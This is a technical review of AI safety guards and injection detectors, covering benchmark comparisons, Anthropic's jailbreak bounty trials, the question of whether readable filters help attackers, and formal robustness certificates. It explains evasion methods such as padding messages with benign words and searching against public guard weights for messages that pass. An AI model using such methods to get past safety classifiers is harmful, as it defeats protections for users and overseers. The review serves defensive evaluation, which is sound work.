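The benchmark combines four datasets, but all 35,938 safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of sentence fragments from the web. The other three datasets contribute only harmful texts, most of them written for or by chatbots. The false-positive rates therefore measure how often guards flag web fragments with low toxicity scores. They don't measure how often a guard would block a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's request for a murder scene.

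A mixture like this also rewards a filter for recognising where a text came from. A filter that flagged everything from the three harmful datasets and passed every web fragment would have 27% recall and 100% precision, beating gpt-oss-safeguard on both measures without judging harm. Nothing suggests that the guards did this. Harsh and colleagues list the single source as a limitation, and they found a consistent ranking when they analysed RealToxicityPrompts separately. But that dataset makes up 85% of the benchmark, so the overall scores mainly measure agreement with one automatic toxicity scorer.

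*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine datasets, balanced between safe and unsafe items. All the samples were relabelled under one list of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled disputes.

### Tests of newer guards

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in June 2026, compares newer guards, including several versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron, on 7,232 prompts. NVIDIA was a partner in the project, so it had an interest in the outcome. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently and publishes the instructions it gave to each guard. It concludes that no single guard is best, because some catch more harm but also block more harmless prompts than others.

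Its main score is the average F1 over three datasets, including ToxicChat and XSTest. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic. In XSTest, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, and the rest are safe but sound alarming. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.56 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on XSTest. Because F1 depends on the share of unsafe prompts, the separate charts of recall and of harmless prompts allowed through are more useful to an operator than the average.

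*Exstill*, a November 2026 paper about a processor for language models, tests two guards, Polyglot-DC1 and Polyglot-DC2. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, came within one F1 point of the Qwen guard of the same size on all four averages in the paper. It wrongly flagged 9.8% of one set of harmless items, less than half the Qwen guard's rate. Llama Guard 4 was 13 to 15 points behind in English. The processor's developers appear to have made the Polyglot guards themselves, so these results need an outside check.

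The stage at which a guard intervenes can matter as much as the choice of guard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guards for agents that act in physical surroundings. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's perceptions and 18.4% when it checked the agent's plans. Adding the camera image to another guard's input reduced false positives from 26.8% to 18.1%, but the benchmark's developers think the image also lets more attacks through because it dilutes the signs of danger.

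### Small classifiers against Prompt Guard and Llama Guard

Several researchers have reported that a small, simple classifier beats a neural guard. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to detect prompt injection, which is text meant to replace a language model's instructions. The SVM uses at most 15,000 features, each a string of three to five characters with a weight that an auditor can look up.

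On 524 texts kept out of training, the SVM had 96.0% recall and an F1 of 0.921. Prompt Guard 2, a neural guard from Meta with 22 million parameters, had 44.4% recall and an F1 of 0.591. A set of 75 hand-written patterns had 99.2% precision but only 14.1% recall. The SVM took 0.3 milliseconds per text on average, and Prompt Guard 2 took 109 milliseconds.

Part of the gap comes from the thresholds, since the SVM flagged 11.2% of harmless texts and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 5.1%. The training data probably matter more. Corll checked that the training and test sets shared no texts, but both cover the same four languages and eight types of attack. Prompt Guard 2 had no training on this collection. The result shows that an operator with labelled examples of the expected attacks can build a very good filter that needs little compute, but not that character strings are a better basis for detection than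 a transformer.

Corll also ran both filters on 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks. The SVM flagged 51.9% of them and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Both rates are too high for a service whose users write about security, but the neural guard was clearly better at telling an attack from a description of one. Raising the SVM's threshold cut its rate to 12.3%, but Corll does not state how much recall this lost.

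The readable features did help to improve the SVM. Models trained on loosely organised data gave weight to fragments of words such as "password" and "confidential", so they were detecting talk about secrets instead of attempts to take control. To fix this, Corll paired harmful and harmless examples that were similar in language, length, topic and format. In an earlier version of the experiment, moving from entirely unpaired to entirely paired training data raised F1 from 0.788 to 0.837. Record-keeping also revealed that the unpaired training set had an 18.6% overlap with the evaluation data, which had inflated its score.

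An older system shows more clearly how much the training data can matter. Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *MoJE*, trained one classifier on word counts for each of four collections of attacks. Each classifier was either a logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees. On held-out parts of the same collections, MoJE caught 90% of attacks and the first Llama Guard caught 36%, both with precision of 95% or more. The team then tried three collections that MoJE had never seen:

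| Unsafe prompts from | MoJE as first trained | MoJE with added classifiers | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 7.1% | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| AttaQ | 0% | 60.4% | 84.6% |
| XSTest | 0% | 47.3% | 78.2% |

The middle column gives recall after the team trained an extra classifier for each new collection. With these classifiers, MoJE overtook Llama Guard on one collection but stayed well behind on the other two. Cornacchia and colleagues present the ease of adding classifiers as an advantage, but it helps only against attacks that somebody has already collected. The original comparison also put Llama Guard at a disadvantage, because one of its four collections came from a game in which players try to extract a secret password, and a guard against harmful content has no reason to block those attempts.

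*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) combines three small neural networks, though their small size doesn't make them readable. They have 47 million parameters in total and run on an ordinary processor in about 50 milliseconds. On 200 prompts from a public benchmark, GuardNet scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 74.7% of the time. Two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better. GuardNet's F1 of 0.92 on the developers' own test is weak evidence, because that test has only 50 prompts and the developers acknowledge some leakage from the training data.

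### Training every detector on the same prompts

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, removed the main unfairness by training all their own detectors on the same 694 prompts. The simplest is a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. Another uses vectors from a neural network that they left unchanged. They also fine-tuned two transformers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

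Some of these detectors also use structural signals, which are hand-written rules with fixed weights. A prompt that tries to cancel earlier instructions gets 3.6 points, and one that asks for disguised output gets 2.8. A prompt that does both gets another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. Signs of an educational or defensive purpose can lower the total unless there is stronger evidence of an attack. The system records which rules fired, so an auditor can reproduce the score by hand.

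The researchers tested every detector in four settings, which they call regimes:

- **Familiar:** 149 prompts from the same sources as the training data.
- **New requests:** 768 prompts that mix harmful requests from one unseen source with ordinary instructions from another.
- **Lookalikes:** 678 prompts that mix injections with harmless prompts deliberately full of suspicious words.
- **Standard injections:** 3,986 prompts from a conventional injection benchmark.

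Each cell in the table gives macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts), followed by recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Both are averages over three random splits of the training data.

| Detector | Familiar | New requests | Lookalikes | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.60 / 28% | 0.50 / 11% | 0.81 / 23% | 0.67 / 4% |
| Words and rules | 0.69 / 29% | 0.59 / 9% | 0.65 / 1% | 0.61 / 2% |
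| Neural vectors | 0.83 / 51% | 0.72 / 19% | 0.61 / 1% | 0.72 / 6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 / 55% | 0.75 / 44% | 0.64 / 11% | 0.64 / 10% |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 / 74% | 0.75 / 34% | 0.73 / 35% | 0.64 / 10% |
| RoBERTa and rules | 0.95 / 56% | 0.75 / 46% | 0.61 / 28% | 0.64 / 12% |

The transformers were the strongest overall. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught three to four times as many new harmful requests as the word model, even though all the detectors were trained on the same examples.

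On the lookalikes, the plain word model surprisingly had the best macro-F1. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to the distinctive vocabulary of the attacks in that benchmark, and they warn against treating the result as general robustness. At the strict threshold, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word model caught 23%. But DeBERTa's figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three divisions, so it is uncertain which model is better at that threshold.

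Adding a few simple hand-written flags for suspicious phrases lowered the word model's macro-F1 on the lookalikes from 0.81 to 0.62, and the full set of structural signals recovered only a little of the loss. This is probably because people wrote the flags with attacks in mind, and the lookalikes contain the same phrases for innocent purposes. An auditor could read every rule and still not foresee this drop without testing the rules on such prompts.

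On the standard injections, the word model beat both transformers on macro-F1, mainly because the transformers' thresholds transferred badly. RoBERTa scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt 84% of the time, compared with 82% for DeBERTa and 74% for the word model. Better calibration would probably have put the transformers ahead.

Combining the rules with RoBERTa's output gave small gains at the strict threshold on new requests and standard injections. The gain on lookalikes was larger, from 11% to 28%, although macro-F1 fell. The rules seem most useful when an attack states its purpose openly, and they add little when the harm lies in the meaning of an ordinary-looking sentence.

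A ready-made guard's performance also depended on the setting. Without retraining, the injection scanner from LLM Guard, an open toolkit, had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on standard injections, close to the best detector in the study, but 0.45 on the lookalikes. With false positives limited to 5%, it caught a third of the standard injections and 0.3% of the attacks among the lookalikes.

### Unfamiliar and reworded prompts

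Public benchmarks can overstate a guard's performance if its developers trained it on the same or similar prompts. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. A Qwen guard with 8 billion parameters was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

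These drops are partly due to the mix of prompts, since 93% of the new ones were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of harmful prompts overall and passed 97% of harmless ones. At those rates, the change in mix alone would lower its accuracy from 51% to about 27%. Its measured accuracy on the new prompts was 25%, so it was hardly worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The same calculation predicts about 83% for the Qwen guard, which scored 34%. The mix therefore doesn't explain most of the Qwen guard's drop, but Young can't tell whether the cause is training on the public prompts or a difference in style.

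The new prompts are also few, and Young wrote them expecting some to succeed. The hardest family has 28 prompts, and the best guard caught 25% of them.

Young's tests also found that two of the guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, and some of those answers contained the harmful material the guards should have blocked. A word-count filter cannot fail this way because it does not generate text. An automatic check for long conversational replies flagged 13.6% of one guard's responses and 11.1% of the other's. Software that reads only the guard's verdict would keep such text from the user, but it would still need a rule for responses without a verdict.

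A guard's accuracy can also depend on the template used for its instructions. Young ran five guards with seven templates. The Qwen guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, while a small Google guard's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who changes the template should therefore repeat the tests.

There is less evidence about rewording the attacks themselves. Corll tried reworded prompts from a public benchmark, and both the SVM and Prompt Guard 2 caught about 21%. These prompts turned out to be direct requests for harmful content, not injections, so Corll withdrew the result as a measure of injection detection. Rewording that keeps the meaning but removes the telltale character strings remains an open problem for the SVM. As for altered spelling, Neves and colleagues cite work by Kushnerov and colleagues in which small networks that read words or characters scored an F1 of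 at least 0.96, compared with 0.92 for transformers. The small networks' advantage was clearest on disguised text.

### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Anthropic has published the most extensive attacks by any developer on its own guard. The guard, Constitutional Classifiers, covers questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a list of forbidden questions.

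Anthropic reported in February 2025 that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype in the first trial without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened it to the public for a week. Of the 339 participants who got past at least one question, four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

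Cunningham and colleagues compare that generation of the system with three later designs. They count a weakness as serious if a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
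| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic recommends the last design for production. Testers found only one weakness in it, which is encouraging but limited evidence by itself. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four in the same number of queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer designs are stronger evidence of improvement, since testers found 8 weaknesses, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. The trials also differed in the protected model, and some differed in the questions and rewards.

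The final design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the old design on real traffic. The paper reports an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with 0.38%, an earlier estimate, from 5,000 conversations, of how much the old guard increased refusals. That increase was not statistically significant. The two-stage design refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is in computation, where the final design uses 3.5% as much as the first.

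Bounty programmes can miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Successful attacks can make the model's answers worse. Two of the methods that testers used reduced a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Because the two results differ so much, Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

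All these rates assume that the guard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that disabled blocking for roughly 50,000 contractors, which a more accurate or more readable filter would not have prevented. The setting also disabled logging, so reviewers could find flagged exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts.

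### Whether a readable filter helps attackers

An attacker who has a linear filter's weights can calculate a message's score before sending it, so they can test messages without setting off an alarm. Participants in Anthropic's public trial also got immediate feedback, from an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic believes this made jailbreaks easier to find than they would be in real use.

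The usual reply is that secrecy is a poor defence. In cryptography, the idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The comparison with filters is only partly fair, because a filter has no key, and anyone who knows its weights and threshold can work out every verdict in advance.

Attackers have nevertheless bypassed filters whose internals were secret. Participants in Anthropic's trial had no access to the classifiers' weights, but one found a universal jailbreak within a week. Spammers also got past filters whose word tables they had never seen.

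The argument also applies to many neural guards. All 14 guards in Harsh and colleagues' comparison have public weights, so an attacker can test messages on a private copy. Software can use the weights to search for a message that will pass, even though no person can interpret them. Having a copy of the filter therefore helps an attacker more than being able to read it.

Readability probably gives some extra help to attackers with little skill or computing power, who can read a list of weights but couldn't run a search. It also helps defenders, as when Corll noticed that a model had learned to react to the word "password". None of these evaluations compared attackers who had the weights with attackers who didn't, so the size of either effect is unknown.

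Keeping a classifier's weights secret can still delay attackers. Anthropic's classifiers withstood attacks for the first five days of the trial, and the company deliberately left them unchanged throughout. In real use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain them when it learned of a weakness. An operator who does neither gains little from keeping the weights secret.

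### No benchmark includes a hidden Markov model or a CRF

None of these comparisons includes an HMM or a CRF. Young and Harsh et al. tested only transformer guards, and Artificial Analysis tested language models and a commercial moderation service. The readable alternatives in the other studies are linear classifiers and hand-written rules.

Most of these benchmarks consist of single prompts, and for short ones the omission may not matter much, since the main strength of both models is their use of order. Artificial Analysis lists longer conversations and agents' tool calls among the areas future benchmarks should cover. In intrusion detection, HMMs were good at recognising when a multi-stage attack had begun. Nobody has tested on these benchmarks whether an HMM that followed a conversation, or an agent's commands, would notice a gradual attack that a guard misses when it judges each message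 separately.

*TRACE* scores guards on their verdict and on locating the evidence for it in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. It would therefore suit a test of how well a CRF labels individual sentences or steps. Its comparison did not include a CRF, so nobody knows whether a CRF's labels would locate the evidence better or worse than a neural guard's.

It is also unknown how much accuracy a readable sequence model would lose. Akinrele and Gowda's word model ignores nearly all word order, so its weak results on new requests don't show how well models that use word order would do. A fair test would be to train an HMM, a CRF, a logistic regression and a transformer on the same conversations, keep whole families of attack out of the training data, and compare recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower.

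## What can be proved about each kind of filter

A mathematical proof about a safety filter can concern its code, its decisions or how well those decisions match what is really unsafe. A proof about the code might show that the program adds up the word scores correctly and never crashes. A proof about the decisions might show that the filter blocks every version of a known scam with up to four extra words. Neither would show that the messages the filter blocks are really unsafe. "Unsafe" has no mathematical definition, so people have to judge examples. Mathematics can add only a statistical limit on errors, such as one from conformal risk control, and that limit holds only while new messages resemble the judged examples.

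### How many added words a naive Bayes filter withstands

Suppose a naive Bayes filter blocks any message with log-odds above 0, and a certain spam message scores 6.5. Of all the words in the filter's table, the one most typical of ordinary mail contributes −1.5. A spammer who pads the message can't lower the score by more than 1.5 per added word, and can lower it by exactly that much by repeating this one word. So the filter still blocks the message, whichever k words the spammer adds, exactly when:

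s + k × m > threshold

Here s is the message's score and m is the contribution of the most benign word. Adding four words leaves a score of at least 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5, so the filter still blocks the message. Adding five can lower the score to −1.0, which lets the message pass.

Computing this robustness certificate takes one look-up and one multiplication. The certificate is exact, because whenever it fails, the auditor has an actual message that gets past the filter.

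It shows that the filter is weak. A score of 6.5 means odds of 665 to 1, or a 99.8% probability of spam, yet five words are enough to undo it. The message "Claim your prize before lunch" from the earlier sections scored only 1.90, and a second "lunch" would lower that to −1.50, so for this message the filter isn't guaranteed to withstand even one added word.

The certificate depends on which changes it allows. If the filter counts each word only once, the spammer has to add a different word each time. With contributions of −1.5, −1.2, −1.0, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 for the seven most benign words, the filter withstands six additions but not seven. Replacing a word is more effective than adding one because it also removes the old word's contribution. If the two words that most strongly indicate spam contribute 3.0 and 2.5, replacing one of them leaves a score of at least 2.0, but replacing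 both can lower it to −2.0.

An operator could improve the certificate by capping how much any word may count in a message's favour. But Lowd and Meek's attackers added as many as 150 words. For a message that scores 6.5 to still be blocked after that many additions, no word could lower the score by more than about 0.043, which lowers the odds of spam by about 4%. Such a filter would almost ignore evidence that a message is legitimate, and it would block many long, ordinary messages that contain a few suspicious words.

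### Questions about every possible input

An auditor may also want to know whether any message with two particular warning signs could pass, or whether an extra warning sign could ever make the filter more lenient. Answering these questions requires the filter's decision on every combination of features, and 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compress these verdicts into a decision diagram, a flow chart of questions about the features, in a fixed order, that ends in "yes" or "no". For naive Bayes, the earlier answers affect the verdict only through their running total. If two sets of earlier answers lead to the same verdict whatever the remaining answers are, the algorithm merges them into one point on the chart. The finished diagram always gives the same verdict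 as the original classifier.

One example is a classifier that infers a US congressman's party from 16 votes. There are 65,536 possible voting records, but the diagram representing the classifier has only 630 nodes. For one Republican, the diagram shows that nine of his votes guarantee the classification, however he had voted on the other seven issues. This proves the result for 128 voting records. An auditor could similarly show that a filter blocks any message with nine particular features, whatever else it contains.

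A diagram also makes it easy to check whether a classifier is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never change a positive verdict to a negative one. If every feature of a monotone filter is a warning sign, no one can evade the filter by adding more features. The voting classifier is not monotone.

*Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) uses the same diagrams to verify a classifier's behaviour as well as explain it. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) translates a similar diagram into logic, so that a general-purpose solver can check monotonicity and if-then rules.

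Building the diagram can take a very long time, even for naive Bayes. Shih and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. ("Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

The proof uses the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose each feature adds its number to the score if present and subtracts it if absent, so that a score of zero means the two groups balance. If the numbers can be split equally, fewer than half of the possible inputs have a positive score; otherwise exactly half do. For example, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can balance, since 3 = 2 + 1, and three of the eight inputs have a positive score. With 4, 2 and 1, which can't balance,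 four do. A decision diagram makes it easy to count the inputs with a positive score, so anyone who could always build one quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

For naive Bayes with n yes-or-no features, the diagram needs at most about 2^(n/2) nodes. This limit is roughly 33,000 nodes for 30 features, but a diagram that reached it for a vocabulary of 10,000 words would be too large to build.

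*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) tested a faster method on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features, all using general Bayesian networks, in which features can depend on each other. With a four-hour limit per problem, the new method solved 492 and the previous best solved 166. One problem with 22 features and about 4.2 million possible inputs took 30 seconds instead of almost seven hours. These methods are therefore practical for a filter that uses a few dozen named facts, but not for one that uses every word in the language.

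### Where hidden Markov models become hard

The forward recursion scores one sequence quickly. An auditor might also want to find the sequence of commands to which the attack model assigns the highest probability, to see whether it looks like an attack. Viterbi decoding finds the most probable path through the hidden states, but that path may not produce the most probable sequence, because several paths can produce the same commands. Suppose sequence X has one path with a probability of 0.3, and sequence Y has four paths with a probability of 0.1 each. Viterbi decoding returns the path for X, although Y is more probable overall.

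Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001), in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models*, proved that it is NP-hard to find the sequence to which a hidden Markov model (HMM) gives the highest probability, or to approximate that probability within any constant factor. They also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the total difference between the probabilities that two HMMs give to all sequences. Simulation can still estimate this total. When one HMM models normal sequences and the other models attacks, the total determines the lowest error rate any filter could achieve if both models were correct.

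The problem is easier when only one path can produce each sequence. The most probable path then gives the most probable sequence, so Viterbi decoding is enough. This is true of models whose state is just the last few characters, such as the simpler compression models used on spam.

de la Higuera and Oncina (2011), in *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String*, give a method for sequences that are not too improbable. At any given length, at most 1,000 different openings can have a probability of 0.001 or more, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The search extends only those openings and drops the rest. But if each command has a probability of about 0.5 given the earlier ones, a sequence of 100 commands has a probability below 10^−30, and the number of openings to keep becomes unmanageable.

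*The Big-O Problem* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when sequences can be any length, no program can determine for every pair of HMMs whether their likelihood ratio has an upper limit, or whether it ever exceeds a given value. So no general tool can always determine whether any sequence would set off the filter's alarm. If only one path can produce each sequence, a program can check in polynomial time whether the ratio has an upper limit.

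An auditor can easily check whether two HMMs give every sequence the same probability. This helps when the models' states are numbered differently but the models may be the same filter.

NP-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than it may appear, because whether P equals NP is still an open question. A polynomial-time method for any of these NP-hard problems would prove that they are equal. To get more precise lower bounds on running time, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so lower bounds that relied on it have lost their support. The NP-hardness results don't depend on it. The refutation also doesn't make large problems easy by itself. A method that takes 2^√n steps would be faster than the hypothesis allowed, but would still need 2^100 steps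 for a problem of size 10,000.

### Monitors with a proof of correctness

Proofs about HMMs become possible, and sometimes practical, when the length of sequences is limited. Van der Maas and Junges build monitors that replace the HMM's calculations with a small table. The table gives the monitor's next state for each current state and new observation, so the monitor does no arithmetic while it runs. A monitor is correct if it raises an alarm on every sequence whose probability of danger is above the threshold and on none whose probability is below it.

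In the example of a car on an icy road, suppose the threshold is 25% and sequences have at most three readings. A monitor that raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row is correct, because the probability that the car has left the road exceeds the threshold only after the second of them.

To build a larger monitor, their program constructs a table that agrees with the HMM on the sequences tried so far, then searches for a sequence on which the two disagree. If it finds one, it adds that sequence to the list and repeats both steps. If no such sequence exists, the program has proved the monitor correct. Checking that the monitor handles a given sequence wrongly is easy, but proving that no such sequence exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

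The table gives the time needed to prove that a monitor raises no false alarms in five of their tests.

| System | States in the HMM | States in the monitor | Longest sequence | Sequences covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | 132 | 31 | 10 | 10^21 | 6 seconds |
| Airport | 128 | 394 | 10 | 10^13 | 8 minutes |
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 489 | 16 | 10^10 | 81 minutes |
| Icy road | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10^4 | Under 1 second |
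| Icy road | 3 | 2 | 25 | 10^11 | 21 minutes |

For the refuelling system, a similar proof that the monitor misses no alarms covered 10^22 sequences. The program searches without listing every sequence, which explains why the proof covering the most sequences was the fastest apart from the trivial case. The main obstacle is the length of the sequences, since going from 10 readings to 25 raised the time from under a second to 21 minutes, even for an HMM with three states. The Unix traces that Warrender and colleagues studied were much longer, typically about a thousand system calls.

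The proofs revealed errors that testing did not. Van der Maas and Junges also built monitors by checking up to 100,000 random sequences instead of using a proof, and 6 of the 38 monitors built this way missed alarms.

However, all these proofs take the HMM as given. They cover even very unusual sequences, so an attacker can't make the monitor disagree with the HMM by choosing a strange one. But attackers can make the HMM itself wrong by changing how they behave. If the HMM estimates that a certain sequence is dangerous 10% of the time and attackers start using that sequence, the true figure rises but the estimate doesn't, so the monitor still raises no alarm.

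### Exact verification of neural networks

A naive Bayes filter is easy to certify because each word contributes the same amount in every message, which isn't true of a neural network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which units are at 0, the network becomes a linear formula whose lowest value is easy to find. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 patterns of units at 0. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verification program Reluplex in 2017, proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

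Faster methods give up exactness. They start with a range for each input and compute a range for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose a network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The two units are never positive together, so the sum never exceeds 1. But the method treats each unit's range separately, and two ranges of 0 to 1 give an upper bound of 2. If the safety property is that the sum stays below 1.5, the method can't prove it, even though it holds. Handling positive and negative x separately would fix this, but each such split can double the work.

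Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, judge that exact solvers need too much computation for deep transformers, and that the bounds from faster tools grow too loose to be useful over many layers. On their account, no current tool can prove a useful property of a complete transformer guard. Binarised neural networks, which allow only two values for each weight and activation, are an exception. An auditor can translate such a network exactly into logic and count its faulty inputs, but none of the guards in this comparison is binarised.

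It is also harder to define a useful property to prove for text than for images. For an image classifier, a natural property is that changing each pixel by less than 1% never alters the verdict, since people would hardly notice such a change. Text has no equivalent, because changing one word may reverse a message's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomised smoothing, treats the guard as a black box. The system runs the guard on many randomly altered copies of a message and takes a vote. One version for text deletes each word with a probability of 90% and blocks the message if the guard flags more than half of the copies.

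Suppose an attacker adds k words. The chance that the random deletion removes all of them is 0.9^k, and the guard then sees just what it would have seen without the attack. So:

share of copies flagged after the attack ≥ 0.9^k × share flagged before

If the guard flagged 95% of copies of the original message, it still flags at least 50.5% after six words are added, and the system still blocks the message. With seven added words, the guaranteed share falls to 45.4%, so the certificate covers at most six.

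The reasoning holds for any guard, even one with billions of weights. But the guard has to judge a 50-word message from about five words at a time, which few guards could do well without special training. Deleting only half of the words would give the guard more to read, but a single added word could halve the share of copies flagged to 47.5%, leaving no certificate. The operator could block a message if 10% of its copies are flagged, which would extend the certificate to 21 added words but also block many harmless messages that look harmful in fragments.

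Unlike the naive Bayes certificate, this one isn't exact. It can fail at seven words even when no set of seven words would get the message through. The system also has to estimate the share from a sample of copies, perhaps a thousand for each message, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Other versions of smoothing add random noise to the vectors inside a network and certify all vectors within a certain distance. Kezins and colleagues note that this works for large transformers but requires retraining the classifier with noise. The certificate also doesn't show which real messages lie within that distance.

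### Proofs about a guard's last layer

Kezins and colleagues therefore tried to verify only the last layer of the guard. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. As in LeanGuard, the last layer is a head that scores a single vector for the whole message. The team tested whether the head provably flags every vector in a region associated with harm.

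To define the region, they ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew the smallest box around the resulting vectors, after rotating the axes to fit the data. The lowest score in the box is then easy to find:

lowest score = the sum, over every dimension i, of the smaller of wᵢ × lᵢ and wᵢ × uᵢ, plus b

Here wᵢ is the head's weight for dimension i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits in that dimension, and b is a constant. If the lowest score is above the threshold, the head flags everything in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one step per dimension.

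Every test with boxes failed, across all three classifiers and two thresholds, whether it used a single box or a set of smaller boxes around clusters of vectors.

A failing point in a box may not correspond to any text. Suppose four harmful texts have the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the head scores each text by adding its two numbers and 2.5. The scores are 4.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so a head with a threshold of 0 flags all four texts. The box around them has a corner at (−2, −1), which scores −0.5, so the test fails even though no known text is near that corner. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and real texts may never produce the failing corner, where every dimension takes its worst value at once. Nobody can turn that vector back into words to check, because it is a compressed summary of a whole message.

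Kezins and colleagues reply that the failures reflect real faults. Among the 10,000 texts used to draw the boxes, they found several that the classifiers already missed. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds. These misses are genuine, but they make the proof unnecessary for the single boxes, because any box that contains a missed text has to fail, and running the classifier on the texts is enough to find the misses. For the smaller boxes, it is less clear which failures involve a real miss, because the clustering method can leave out isolated texts.

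The finding does show the limits of a small test set. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, the Llama classifier caught every harmful one and was right on 98.5% of the full set. Yet it gave at least one of 10,000 harmful texts a 0.3% probability of harm.

Passing the test would not have proved much either, because a new harmful text may fall outside the box. When Kezins and colleagues drew a box from 9,900 texts and checked it against 100 others, the Llama box contained only 23% of them. They conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area.

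The number of dimensions could explain much of this by itself. A new text falls outside the box if its value in even one dimension is higher or lower than those of all earlier texts. With 9,900 earlier texts, the chance of this in any one dimension is about 1 in 5,000. If the dimensions were independent, a new text would fall inside the box about 44% of the time with 4,096 dimensions and 86% of the time with 768, the number in the smallest GPT-2. The GPT-2 box contained 83% of the new texts. So the Llama model's harmful texts may be somewhat more scattered, but a low figure was to be expected.

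The boxes can also be too large. The GPT-2 box contained at least 44% of the harmless test texts. A classifier that passed the test on this box would flag every one of those texts, so operators should not want a classifier that passes.

The team also tried a probabilistic definition of the harmful region, fitting one or more bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculating how much of the total probability lies above the threshold. The table compares this figure, which they call a probabilistic certificate, with the share of the 100 harmful test texts that each classifier caught at the same threshold.

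| Classifier | Probabilistic certificate | Harmful test texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |

The two columns differ widely for BERT and Llama. The certificate is exact for vectors that follow the fitted distribution, but the vectors of harmful texts may not follow it. The certificate is therefore better treated as an estimate of recall, and for these classifiers, measuring the share of harmful test texts caught is probably more reliable.

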